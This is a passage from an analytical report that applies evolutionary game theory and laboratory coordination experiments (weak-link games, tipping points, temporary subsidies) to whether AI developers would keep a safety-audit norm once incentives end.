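| 60 | 20 | 1 in 175 billion |

Binmore and Samuelson's worry about time therefore holds for an industry of sixty developers. In an industry of six, it holds only for the norm's recovery, which would take millennia to happen by accident, whereas the norm could collapse within a few years.

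Waits can be short in large populations too. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, found that history largely determines the outcome when everyone in a large population interacts with everyone else, but that the risk-dominant equilibrium can plausibly take over in a reasonable time when people interact only with a few neighbours. Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, explain that a small, close-knit group can switch to the risk-dominant action after a few mistakes and then keep to it, whatever outsiders do. Since this happens in many groups at once, the wait does not grow with population size.

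Without a permanent charge, skipping audits is the risk-dominant action, so local interaction would speed up the norm's collapse. Two developers that compete mainly with each other, perhaps in medical software, could both stop auditing and not resume, even while the rest of the industry kept auditing.

Kreindler and Young found that change can be fast even when everyone interacts with everyone, if mistakes are common enough. In their model, people make a mistake less often when it would reduce their payoff more. Below a critical level of noise, the time needed for change grows exponentially with the population, but above that level it stays under a fixed limit however large the population is. With an initial error rate of about 5 per cent, most people switch to the risk-dominant action within 20 to 50 periods.

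Binmore and Samuelson's own model also shortens the wait. Its players, called "muddlers", don't work out the best reply. A player who is disappointed with a result drops the strategy and copies someone chosen at random. One mistake is then enough to start a change, because copying can spread the new strategy. In the example with 100 players, this cuts the wait to about 3 × 10⁵ periods. It can also change which equilibrium the players end up in. Best-reply players cross the tipping threshold when enough of them err at once, so only the threshold's position matters. Muddlers have to reach it step by step while payoffs push them back, so the strength of that push matters too. As a result, they sometimes end up in the payoff-dominant equilibrium even when it is not risk-dominant. In some versions of the game, "all safe" therefore has a better chance than the count of mistakes suggests.

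### Growing industries

The calculations so far hold the number of developers fixed. Sandholm and Pauzner (1997), in *Evolution, Population Growth, and History Dependence*, let the population grow while people keep making mistakes at the same rate. Each newcomer adopts the best reply at the time. As the population grows, it takes more simultaneous mistakes to dislodge a norm, so the chance of a switch falls over time. If that chance falls fast enough, the population eventually stops switching. If mistakes are also very rare, the population almost certainly keeps the first equilibrium it reaches, whether or not that equilibrium is risk-dominant.

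This requires only very slow growth. The population only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of time, so it might double between the thousandth period and the millionth. If growth is slower, the risk-dominant equilibrium still prevails. Sandholm and Pauzner also consider populations of a fixed size, and conclude that history should decide the outcome unless the period of interest is longer than an exponential function of the population's size.

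This is the best theoretical case for a temporary intervention. If a government could establish auditing while the industry was small, and newcomers then adopted it, the norm might soon be too widespread for accidents to dislodge. But it would first have to survive the early years, when two lapses are enough to endanger it. The number of leading developers might also stay the same, or shrink through mergers. And an industry that grew up without audits would be just as hard to change. Sandholm and Pauzner give the example of the QWERTY keyboard, which they don't expect people to abandon without a centralized effort.

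They show that a falling error rate can have the same effect as a growing population. A falling error rate may be more relevant to six developers, since lapses could become rarer as auditing becomes routine. It takes two lapses to endanger the norm, so for the norm to have a chance of lasting forever, the error rate would have to fall slightly faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds. An error rate that started at 5 per cent would have to be below 0.5 per cent by the hundredth round.

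### Mistakes that depend on the situation

Counting mistakes works only if they are about equally likely in both equilibria. Bergin and Lipman (1996) argue in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations* that there is often no reason to assume this. In their example, two players get 8 each if both choose the first action and 6 each if both choose the second. If they choose differently, the one who chose the first action gets 0 and the other gets 4. The second action is risk-dominant, so the standard theory predicts it. But if mistakes are really experiments, people who all get 8 have no reason to experiment, while people who all get 6 might hope to find something better.

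Bergin and Lipman therefore set the error rate at ε around the worse equilibrium and at ε to the power a around the better one. In a large population, the prediction reverses if a is greater than 1.5. Making mistakes ten times rarer around the better equilibrium, for example, would not be enough, because a fixed ratio stops mattering as ε approaches zero. They also prove more generally that, for any long-run outcome possible without mistakes, some choice of small error rates makes it the prediction with mistakes. The theory's sharp predictions therefore depend on assumptions about how error rates vary, not just on adding mistakes.

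In the rough calculation above for six developers, the two equilibria are equally durable if the error rate under "all safe" is the square of the rate under "all unsafe". If developers in an unaudited industry try an audit 5 per cent of the time, "all safe" lasts longer only if auditing developers lapse less than 0.25 per cent of the time. If unaudited developers try an audit 20 per cent of the time, a lapse rate below about 4 per cent is enough. Neither case is absurd, so the prediction that auditing is the fragile norm is far from certain.

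Bilancini and Boncinelli (2019), in *The evolution of conventions under condition-dependent mistakes*, assume that people err more often after earning less. They find that the payoff-dominant convention wins if pairs of players stay together long enough. If pairs break up quickly, the convention with the better worst-case payoff can win, even when it is not risk-dominant. Mistakes spread in that case because one person's mistake lowers their partner's payoff, which makes the partner more likely to err with someone new. AI developers are more like lasting pairs, since they face the same rivals for years, but each developer faces all its rivals at once. In the auditing game, a developer that skips audits also does better when its rival pays for one, which the model rules out.

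In the laboratory experiments that Bilancini and Boncinelli review, people mostly choose the best reply to recent behaviour, and deviate less often when they would lose more by it. There are also signs that they err more often when their payoffs fall. These two tendencies have opposite implications for auditing. A developer loses 1 point by lapsing alone under "all safe" and 2 by auditing alone under "all unsafe", so lapses should be more common than attempts at auditing. But developers earn 4 under "all safe" and only 2 under "all unsafe", so they have less reason to try something else when all are safe.

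A permanent charge of 1 point helps on the first count. With it, a lone lapse loses 2 points instead of 1, and a lone audit loses 1 point instead of 2. The charge also makes "all unsafe" less rewarding, which should encourage experiments. So the case for a small lasting change in payoffs is stronger than the prediction that auditing would collapse without one.

### What would count as a mistake for an AI company?

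In the models, mistakes are independent and people soon correct them. Few events that might disturb an auditing norm are like that. A new developer that launches without an audit comes closest. If the six existing developers all audit, each still has five auditing rivals out of six and continues, while the newcomer would gain by joining them. The six would also continue if two such newcomers arrived at once, but not if three did, because each would then have only five auditing rivals out of eight, which is below two thirds. Newcomers who arrive one at a time and join the norm therefore strengthen it, but several arriving together without audits could break it.

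A developer that never audits is more dangerous to the norm than one that sometimes forgets. The other five can sustain the norm without it, but each then has exactly four auditing rivals, so a single lapse puts the norm at risk. If each of the five mistakenly skips an audit 5 per cent of the time, at least one will lapse in about 23 per cent of rounds.

A change of chief executive can affect a company's audits for years. If the new chief executive dislikes audits, the company may skip several in a row, which makes it more likely that a second company will lapse before the first has returned. Suppose each auditing developer still has a 5 per cent chance of starting to skip in any round, but then skips four releases instead of one. In the long run, each developer would be skipping about 17 per cent of the time. If the others did not react, two or more would be skipping in about 28 per cent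 of rounds, compared with 3 per cent when lapses last one round. If the new chief executive dislikes audits so much that the company gains by skipping them whatever the others do, its payoffs have changed and it has become a permanent holdout.

Some breaches may be deliberate. Bilancini and Boncinelli describe models of "intentional" mistakes, in which people depart from a convention only in ways that could lead to something better for them. In the coordination game, this would protect auditing, because no developer prefers "all unsafe" to "all safe". A developer in an unaudited industry, however, might start auditing in the hope that others would follow. But a developer might also breach the norm because one launch is unusually valuable, so that skipping the audit is worth 5 points that time instead of 3. That breach isn't a mistake, because the game is a prisoner's dilemma for that release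 and skipping is the best reply.

Such temptations are likely to affect several developers at once, for example when a technical breakthrough starts a race to release. A large population then no longer protects the norm, because that protection depends on developers making mistakes independently. If each round had a 1 per cent chance of an event that made every developer skip its audit, the norm would last at most 100 rounds on average, whether the industry had six developers or sixty. A permanent charge of 1 point might not prevent such a collapse, but with six developers it would cut the average time for auditing to return from 11,000 rounds to 31.

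## In experiments, does coordination last after the incentive is removed?

The models in the previous two sections assume how people respond when a subsidy ends or a rival lapses, but economists have also tried to observe the response directly. They paid volunteers to play a coordination game, let each group settle into the bad equilibrium, raised the reward for cooperating, and later lowered it. Some groups kept cooperating afterwards. Others returned to the bad equilibrium, although every member would have earned more if they had all kept cooperating.

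### One careless member is enough

Most of these experiments use the *weak-link game*, also known as the minimum-effort game. Each member of a group chooses a level of effort without knowing the others' choices. Effort costs money, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* (Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, 2011) compares this to getting a plane away on time, where late baggage handlers delay the flight however fast the cleaners work. Any level of effort is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, because a member who does more than the rest wastes the extra effort, and one who does less loses more in reward than they save in effort.

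Some safety problems resemble the weak-link game. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) analyse airlines deciding whether to invest in security. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't, so screening is worth less to each airline when fewer of the others do it. The six AI developers would be in a similar position if one accident at the least careful of them turned customers and legislators against the whole industry. But in the auditing example, auditing is worthwhile for a developer if four of its five rivals do it, whereas in the weak-link game all five would have to.

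In the classic experiment, large groups failed to coordinate on the best outcome. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had seven groups of 14 to 16 people choose a number from 1 to 7 in each of ten rounds. Everyone would have earned the most if all had chosen 7. According to Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit, no group's lowest choice ever exceeded 4, and it never stayed above 1 for more than three rounds. Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, add that 72 per cent of the players were choosing 1 by the tenth round, but that pairs playing the same kind of game almost always reach the best outcome.

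Group size matters so much because a single refusal spoils the result, as with Lewis's millionaire. A player who is 95 per cent sure that each of the others will do their part can be 95 per cent sure of a good outcome in a pair, but only 46 per cent sure in a group of sixteen. A larger group therefore makes a weak-link norm more fragile, although it made the auditing norm safer.

### A bonus that rises and falls

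Brandts and Cooper wanted to know whether a group stuck at the bottom could get out. They put students in Barcelona and Cleveland into 58 "firms" of four, which stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, each student chose to spend 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours on a task that stood for hard work, and earned:

200 − 5 × (own hours) + B × (lowest hours in the firm)

The currency was the "experimental peseta", with 500 to the dollar or euro. The bonus rate B was 6 for the first ten rounds and could change after rounds 10 and 20. Students learned each new rate only when it took effect.

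At a bonus of 6, working 40 hours instead of none costs a student 200 pesetas for certain. The bonus pays 240 pesetas if all three colleagues also work 40 hours, for a net gain of 40 pesetas, or eight cents, but pays nothing if any of them does no work. Working 40 hours is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that all three will do the same is at least 200/240, or five sixths. If the three decide independently, the student has to be 94 per cent sure of each. In general, for a bonus of B, the confidence needed in each colleague is the cube root of 5/B.

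| Bonus rate | Gain if all four go from 0 to 40 hours | Loss from going alone | Confidence needed in each colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40 | 200 | 94% |
| 8 | 120 | 200 | 85% |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 79% |
| 14 | 360 | 200 | 71% |

(Brandts and Cooper's working paper prints 76 per cent for a bonus of 14, but its own payoff formula gives 71.)

After ten rounds at the low bonus of 6, 45 of the 58 firms had at least one member who did nothing, and in 26 of those nobody did anything. The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 firms, including 38 where at least one member was doing nothing. By round 20, all four members were working the full 40 hours in 15 of those 38 firms, while 11 still had a member doing nothing. The bonus stayed at 6 in the other ten firms. Some students in those firms tried harder when the new block of rounds began, but average effort was back to its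 old level by round 15.

Bigger raises did not work better. Seven of the 24 stuck firms reached full effort at a bonus of 14, compared with 8 of 14 firms at the two lower rates, although the last column of the table would lead one to expect the opposite. Brandts and Cooper conclude that the raise worked mainly as a signal. The students probably knew already that they would all be better off working, but they needed an occasion to start together, and any raise that everybody could see provided one. When the raise to 14 came ten rounds later, the students who responded to it tended to give up sooner if others didn't follow, although the statistical evidence for this is weak.

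Evolutionary models in which people respond only to past results may be too pessimistic about how readily a group will follow a lead. In the stuck firms, students who still did nothing in the first round after the raise averaged 14 hours in the second. Brandts and Cooper also simulated the game with a standard learning model, to which they added some forward-looking players. In the simulation, the players who were equally slow to respond averaged less than 3 hours in the second round, and effort then fell back. The real students seem to have guessed why their colleagues had suddenly started working.

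In the last ten rounds, Brandts and Cooper cut the bonus in 19 of the firms that had been getting 14. Where it fell to 10, the average minimum effort rose. The ten firms that went back to a bonus of 6 are the better test of a temporary incentive. Eight of them had a minimum effort above zero when the bonus was cut, and four of those eight kept or regained their earlier level. In two, all four members went on working 40 hours to the end. In the other six, somebody cut back at once, after which two firms recovered and four settled at a lower level.

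Whether a firm recovered depended on how the others reacted when one person first cut their hours. In the two firms that recovered, the others kept their hours up and that person returned to working more. In the other four, at least one other person cut their hours in the next round, which gave everyone else a reason to do the same. For six developers, this would mean that how the others respond to the first skipped audit matters at least as much as the skipped audit itself.

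In the published version of the study, Brandts and Cooper (2006) conclude that reducing the incentive has "little effect on behavior" once a group has coordinated. That conclusion fits the cut to 10 much better than the cut to 6. After the cut to 6, average effort fell sharply, though it stayed above its level before the raise. The sample is also tiny, and four survivals out of eight are compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from about 16 to 84 per cent.

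Ten rounds are also too few to show how long the surviving groups would have kept coordinating. *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure* (Dong, Montero and Possajennikov, 2015) extends risk dominance to this game with a rule that favours the highest effort only if the number of players is smaller than the bonus rate divided by the cost of effort. With four players and a cost of 5, the bonus would have to be above 20. By this rule, the students who worked hard were already in the riskier equilibrium when the bonus was 14, and the cut to 6 made it riskier.

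Dong and colleagues also tested whether a leader could raise effort without a change in the bonus. They used the same game, kept the bonus at 6, and randomly picked one player to either suggest an effort level or choose first while the others watched. Neither kind of leader produced a lasting increase in groups already stuck at low effort. When groups had a leader from the start, about 30 to 40 per cent avoided falling to the lowest effort level. One member ignoring the leader was enough to make hard work pointless for the rest.

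An announcement can work better when effort costs less relative to what it can bring in. In Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit's game, effort costs half of what it can bring in, compared with five sixths in the low-bonus game. The researchers gave every player a written instruction to choose the highest number and also read it aloud, so that everyone knew that everyone had heard it. This worked in groups that stayed together, but when the researchers reshuffled the players between rounds, only a bonus worked. AI developers are more like the groups that stay together, so the result is mildly encouraging for joint commitments, provided that the payoffs aren't as unfavorable as in the low-bonus game.

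### Rewards that worked only while they lasted

Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with “all-or-none” group-level incentives*, got a more discouraging result. They too let groups fall to the inefficient outcome in a weak-link game before adding a temporary incentive, but theirs was a flat reward or penalty that depended on the group's result. Some incentives were substantial and others nominal, and some targeted only the best outcome while others covered more than one. All of them improved coordination while they were in force, but groups tended to return to the inefficient outcome after the incentives were removed.

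The two studies conflict less than their abstracts suggest. Brandts and Cooper's optimism rests partly on firms whose bonus fell from 14 to 10, still well above the starting level of 6. Hamman and colleagues removed their incentives completely, so their results are better compared with the ten firms whose bonus returned to 6. Only four of those ten still had a gain at the end. With numbers that small, the same tendency could have produced both results.

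If the difference is real, the relapse in Hamman and colleagues' experiment needs an explanation other than the form of the incentive. Brandts and Cooper's bonus paid for every step, so a firm that went from 0 to 20 hours earned more immediately and could climb further, while a flat reward for the best outcome pays nothing for getting halfway. But this would mostly affect how many groups succeed while the reward is in place, and Hamman and colleagues' incentives did succeed during that time.

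One possibility is that players see a flat reward as the only reason to cooperate. A player who thinks the others worked only for the reward will expect them to stop once it is removed, and in a weak-link game that expectation is enough to make stopping sensible. Brandts and Cooper only reduced their bonus, so the change was less abrupt.

The feedback players get may matter too. Brandts and Cooper showed each student all four effort levels after every round, whereas earlier weak-link experiments had shown only the lowest. In related work, they found that groups who saw only the lowest were much less likely to recover after a raise. A student who sees three colleagues at 40 hours and one at 10 knows that the firm is close to coordinating at 40, while a student who sees only the 10 may well give up. These are conjectures, and settling them would take an experiment that removed both kinds of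 incentive from otherwise identical groups.

Other evidence also suggests that history can matter in these games. In *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, Romero derived conditions under which a weak-link game should show hysteresis and confirmed the predictions in the laboratory. The results suggest that a temporary change can substantially increase coordination. The relapses in Hamman and colleagues' groups were therefore not inevitable, but they were consistent with the theory, since both equilibria existed after the incentive was removed.

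### Subsidizing two players out of six

*Facilitating Pareto-Optimal Coordination by Subsidies in Deterministic and Stochastic Payoff Settings* (Gong, Heal and colleagues, 2011) reports the experiment closest to the auditing example, based on Kunreuther and Heal's airline example. Six players each decided 20 times whether to pay 32 tokens for protection against losing 100. Protection was complete only if everyone bought it, because an unprotected player's loss could spread to the rest. A player was better off buying protection only if at least four of the other five did too, the same threshold as for the six developers.

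In some groups, two of the six players got a subsidy of 22 tokens, which made protection worth buying whatever the others did. The same six people, who hadn't known there would be a second part, then played another 20 rounds without the subsidy. In 22 of the 48 groups, chance decided whether a player lost the 100 tokens, while in the other 26, players lost the average amount for certain. The table shows how often players chose protection.

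| | Groups without a subsidy, first 20 rounds | Groups with a subsidy, first 20 rounds | The subsidized groups after it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses decided by chance | 71% | 79% | 79% |
| Losses certain | 64% | 74% | 68% |

The improvement lasted when losses depended on chance, but more than half of it disappeared when losses were certain. Gong and colleagues attribute this decline to *crowding out*, in which a payment displaces people's other reasons for doing something. In a survey after the game, 43 per cent of the players with certain losses said that the lower cost was the only reason to buy protection, compared with 22 per cent of those whose losses depended on chance. Most of the second group thought that protection was safer and assumed that others wanted to be safe too.

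The survey supports that explanation, but it is also consistent with a less hopeful one. Someone who dislikes risk may buy protection for their own sake, even when few others do. The subsidy may have introduced some players to a purchase that they then preferred, as India's cash shortage may have done for electronic wallets. Their continued purchases would then reflect a taste for safety that doesn't depend on others' cooperation, and the experiment would be weaker evidence about norms than it seems. Gong and colleagues' other sign of crowding out is weak. When losses were certain, nearly everyone ended up protected in five of thirteen groups with a subsidy, compared with seven of thirteen without one.

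Risk does not always help people coordinate, either. In *Interdependent security experiments*, players rarely all paid to reduce a shared risk, and they did slightly worse than players in similar coordination games without risk. For AI developers, Gong and colleagues' study raises the question of what a company thinks an audit is for. A company that sees it as protection against a disaster of its own has a reason to continue after the subsidy ends, but one that sees it as a chore the government pays for has no such reason and will probably expect its rivals to feel the same way.

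### When stopping pays

The experiments described so far all used coordination games. Public-goods games are instead prisoner's dilemmas for larger groups. Suppose four players get $20 each and can put any of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among them. A dollar in the pot returns only 50 cents to the person who gave it, so each player earns most by giving nothing, whatever the others do. Yet if everyone gave everything, they would all double their money. A large enough fine for keeping money would get players to contribute, but standard theory predicts that contributions will collapse when the fine ends.

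*Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate* (Lefebvre and Stenger, 2020) tested temporary rewards and punishments, both monetary and non-monetary, in public-goods games. Both rewards and punishments significantly increased contributions, and the title of an earlier version, *Long-lasting effects of temporary incentives in public good games*, indicates that some of the effect remained after the incentives ended. Gong and colleagues describe a field study by Meier (2007) with the opposite result. Subsidies made people more willing to give to charity in the short run but reduced total contributions in the long run. Meier suggests that one reason may be that people conclude from an incentive that nobody would give without it.

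A lasting effect in a public-goods game is consistent with the distinction between the two payoff tables at the start of this report. Experimenters control how much money each choice earns, but they can't control how players feel about taking advantage of people who contributed. In the auditing version of the prisoner's dilemma, "both safe" would become an equilibrium if guilt lowered the payoff from skipping the audit by more than 1 point. Guilt can outweigh the small sums that students play for, but a company might have to give up a product launch to act on it.

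### From students to companies

Many groups in the experiments stopped coordinating even though the payoffs made coordination worth keeping and every player could see them. An industry whose members are unsure of one another's payoffs faces at least the same risk. The experiments don't show how often an audit norm would survive among AI developers, and some differences between the experiments and the industry suggest that companies would do better than the students.

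Companies can talk to each other, whereas Brandts and Cooper did not let their students communicate. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit report that in a later study by Brandts and Cooper, messages from a manager got firms out of the trap more effectively than bonuses did. The leaders of AI companies also know one another. *Measuring "Group Cohesion" to Reveal the Power of Social Relationships* (Gächter, Starmer and Tufano, 2022) found in a series of experiments, including a preregistered replication, that groups whose members felt close to each other were very likely to reach the better equilibria in weak-link games. That finding is encouraging for friendly laboratories but offers little reassurance about bitter rivals.

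When a bonus ends, the students keep only their memories and expectations, whereas a real subsidy could also leave behind cheaper audits or customers who ask for them. The experiments therefore test only one way a temporary incentive could have a lasting effect, and probably the most fragile one.

Other differences make the experiments look too favourable. Nobody could join or leave a firm, and no round was worth ten times as much as the others. The average student in Cleveland earned about $26 for the whole session, and one who kept cooperating while waiting for colleagues to start cooperating again risked 40 cents a round. A developer that kept auditing alone while it waited for its rivals could lose many customers.

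Companies can also often choose whether to take part. *Coordination with Endogenous Contracts* (Cooper, Ioannou and Qi, 2017) used a version of Brandts and Cooper's game in which some students got a high bonus through a market and others got it at random. The high bonus was roughly twice as effective when it came through the market. The paper attributes 73 per cent of the difference to selection, because the students who got the high bonus through the market were the ones who already expected their colleagues to work. The students left with the low bonus did correspondingly worse, so the market made almost no difference overall. Companies that sign a voluntary accord could likewise comply well because of which companies chose to sign, and their compliance would then be weak evidence of what would happen if the rest had to join.

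Finally, the end of the incentive came as a surprise in both Brandts and Cooper's experiment and Gong and colleagues', so players couldn't prepare for it or worry about whether others were preparing. AI companies would probably know the date in advance and might stop auditing before then.

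## How many developers have to move first, and which ones?

In the weak-link experiments, one careless member could ruin a whole group's coordination. Other research has studied how few people it takes to change a whole group's behavior, and the best-known answer is about a quarter, which would be two developers out of six. But in the coordination game, four of the six have to be auditing before the others gain by joining them. Which number is the better guide depends on where the quarter comes from and whether all six developers matter equally.

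### A planted minority

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) put 194 people into ten online groups. In each round, they paired group members at random, and both partners typed a name for a pictured face. Each partner earned 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their partner's answer and didn't know how large the group was, yet every group soon settled on a single name.

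The researchers had planted participants in each group, who then all switched to a new name, such as "Mary", and kept using it until the end. In five groups, the planted participants made up at most 21 per cent of the members, and on average only 6 per cent of the other players were using the new name by the final round. In the other five, they made up 25 to 31 per cent, and most of the group adopted the new name. In one case, one more planted person made the difference between failure and success.

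A quarter of the group was enough because players knew only what their recent partners had typed. A player who knew how many people used each name would keep the old one until half the group had dropped it. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the results, each player remembers about 12 encounters and uses whichever name came up most often. If a quarter of the group uses the new name, a player has about a 1.4 per cent chance of meeting it in at least seven encounters out of 12. If a fifth of the group uses it, the chance is 0.4 per cent. Players who meet the new name that often switch to it, which makes others more likely to switch, while the planted players never switch back. If players remember 100 encounters, the minority needed rises to about 40 per cent.

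Such luck would be of little use to six AI developers, because each can keep track of the other five. Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 per cent figure is not universal.

The new name also cost no more to use than the old one, whereas an audit costs money and delays a launch. In the researchers' simulations, a committed minority could still establish the new name when the old one paid twice as much. The tipping threshold at that payoff ratio is two thirds, as in the auditing game, but the simulated players again relied on small samples of others' choices.

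An even more important limitation for temporary interventions is that the planted minority never withdrew, so the experiment did not test what happens when it leaves. A group that has fully switched to "Mary" would probably keep the name without the minority, since nobody would gain by going back alone. But developers that audit only because a government pays them are a minority that may leave as soon as the payments stop.

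### When everyone comes to prefer the change

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) tested whether players would start a change themselves, without anyone planted among them to start it. The experiment put 1,020 students into 54 "societies", most with 20 members. In each period, students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first, everyone earned more from blue. Then, one by one, players began to earn more from green, until all of them did. Partners who chose different colours both paid a penalty. The penalty was larger for a player whose colour was rarer, so the first to switch paid the most.

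In their model, a player who doesn't expect to influence anyone gains by switching once the share of people choosing green passes

0.5 − 0.5 × b/c

where b is the extra reward for the better colour and c is the largest penalty for a mismatch. If b is 40 per cent of c, for example, the tipping threshold is 30 per cent. Players who think that they can speed up the change will switch sooner. With plausible assumptions about how many such players there are, the model predicts that nearly every society will change if the threshold is below 35 per cent, and that almost none will if it is much higher.

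| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| An opinion poll | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller society | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Prize for the earliest to switch | 43% | 3 of 6 |
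| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the result in 23 of the 24 societies in the first four rows. But in the last five rows the threshold was always 43 per cent, and 16 of the 30 societies changed anyway. The threshold therefore predicts the result well only when nothing else is helping people to coordinate.

*Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (Berger, Efferson and Vogt, 2021) combines these two experiments into a range of 25 to 35 per cent, but the two figures measure different things. The 25 per cent is the size of a committed minority, while the 35 per cent is a tipping threshold, and a society with a higher threshold probably won't change without help. The auditing game's threshold is two thirds, almost double that, so even if all six developers would prefer an audited industry, they would be unlikely to create one unprompted.

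Bad norms lasted partly because players protected them. When players could set the penalty for mismatches, they raised it over time. Those who still preferred blue wanted to deter defectors, while many who would have preferred green wanted to avoid losses during a transition. Players who had just lost a lot from a mismatch were especially likely to raise the penalty. Informal sanctions can therefore sustain unsafe practices as well as safe ones, for instance if investors punish any company that delays a launch.

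The poll is the closest thing in this experiment to a temporary intervention. Players voted once, in period 14, on which colour they preferred. The vote changed nobody's payoffs, yet five of the six societies had switched by the end. A joint commitment by AI developers could work the same way, by showing each developer that the others also want audits.

Rewarding pioneers was less effective. Andreoni and colleagues offered a prize to the four people in a society who had chosen the winning colour for longest. This produced a group of early switchers every time, but only half of the societies followed them, perhaps because the prize gave slightly more cautious players no reason to switch next. Most people who led a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers write that success depended on leaders who persisted despite the personal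 cost. Persisting at a loss is harder for a company with shareholders than for students in an experiment.

### One reluctant developer can stop a cascade

The six developers have so far all had the same threshold. In Berger and colleagues' model, people adopt an environmentally friendly habit once enough others have, and this threshold differs from person to person. Most people have a low threshold for an easy habit, such as switching off the lights in a public bathroom. In one illustration, persuading slightly more than 10 per cent of the population is then enough for everyone else to follow. For a difficult habit, such as giving up flights, it takes more than 90 per cent. If many people refuse whatever others do, there may be no tipping point.

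In a group of six developers, a small change in what one of them requires can determine whether the others start auditing. Suppose one developer will audit regardless, and the other five will join once they have one, two, three, four and five auditing rivals, respectively. The first brings in the second, those two bring in the third, and eventually all six audit. If the developer that needed one auditing rival now needs two, nobody follows the first. The table shows how many developers end up auditing, depending on which ones a government pays to start.

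| Auditing rivals that each developer needs | Nobody paid | One that needs 2 is paid | One that needs 5 is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3, 5, 5 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

In the last row, paying a fairly willing developer to audit brings in two more, but auditing stops spreading at four developers because each of the two holdouts will audit only if all five of its rivals do. Paying one of the holdouts instead gets all six to audit. That holdout keeps auditing after the payment ends, because all five of its rivals are now auditing.

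Efferson, Vogt and Fehr (2020), in *The promise and the peril of using social influence*, likewise advise policymakers not to target the people most open to change. Those people will often follow later without an incentive, while reluctant people may never move on their own. Berger and colleagues warn that targeting reluctant people is risky, because they may also ignore the incentive, and suggest choosing at random as a reasonable compromise. A voluntary accord tends to work against both recommendations, since the companies that sign are likely to be the ones that mind least.

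People's thresholds may also return to their old levels when a payment ends, or rise above them if the payment has displaced other motives. Suppose the paid holdout in the last row refuses to audit at all once the money stops. The other holdout then has only four rivals that audit, so it stops too, but the remaining four developers continue.

### When a choice becomes a badge

A threshold can also depend on what a choice signals about the person making it. *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* (Ehret, Constantino and colleagues, 2022) tested this around the 2020 US presidential election, with groups of 12 that were either all Democrats or all Republicans. Players met in random pairs, chose between two options, and earned more if their choices matched. Once a group had settled on a norm, the researchers changed the payoffs of about half its members so that the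 other option was better for them whatever their partners chose. The rest still did best by matching their partners.

When the two options were the symbols @ and #, the change spread well beyond the people with new payoffs, and the spillover was 69 per cent of the largest possible. When the options were pictures of a triumphant Trump and a triumphant Biden, with the same payoffs, there was no measurable spillover. Some players switched and others didn't, so they kept losing money by failing to match.

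The new incentives stayed in place until the end, so this experiment doesn't test withdrawal either. But it suggests that even a lasting incentive for half of an industry could fail to move the rest if audits became a sign of belonging to one camp. The researchers also describe how a council of local male leaders in Kenya's Meru District banned female genital cutting in the 1950s. Many people saw the council as a puppet of the colonizers, and the ban seems to have strengthened their commitment to the practice. Chinese developers might be similarly suspicious of an audit standard that the White House promotes. Ehret and colleagues suggest weakening the link between the choice and group identity before offering incentives. For audits, that could mean having engineers from several countries write the standard.

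### The tipping set

Ordinary players in these experiments generally had equal influence, so it made sense to count them. AI developers' influence is much less equal. *Social Reinforcement* (Heal and Kunreuther (2010)) defines a *tipping set* as a group whose adoption of a practice leads everyone else to adopt it. A group qualifies if, when its members have to adopt, the only remaining equilibrium is for everyone to adopt. The others need not all gain by adopting immediately, because some may follow only after others have.

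With six equal developers, each gains by joining only if four rivals are already auditing, so any four developers form a tipping set, but three are too few. In a game with the same threshold, Gong and colleagues subsidized only two of six players, too few to make protection worthwhile for the rest.

Now suppose two large developers each have 34 per cent of the market and four small ones each have 8 per cent. Each developer now considers how much of its rivals' combined market share belongs to those that audit, rather than how many of them audit. The threshold is still two thirds.

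| Already auditing | Audited share of rivals, for a large developer | Audited share of rivals, for a small developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both large | – | 74% | All four small ones join |
| Three small | 36% | 26% | Nobody joins |
| All four small | 48% | – | Nobody joins |
| One large, two small | 76% | 54% | The other large one joins, then the last two |

Two large developers are enough, but even four small ones are not. Heal and Kunreuther prove more generally that if each participant's adoption affects all the others equally, whatever the others are doing, a smallest tipping set consists of the participants with the largest effects.

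Starting with the large developers is also cheaper. A government would pay the first one 2 points to audit alone, and then pay both about 0.45 points each until the small ones joined. That is a total of 2.9 points, compared with 8 for the cheapest route with six equal developers. (A point would presumably cost more for a larger company, which would reduce the saving.)

But the norm also becomes easier to destroy. If one large developer stops auditing, the audited share of rivals falls to 63 per cent for the small developers and 48 per cent for the other large one. All five remaining developers would then gain by stopping too. With six equal developers, two had to stop before the norm was at risk.

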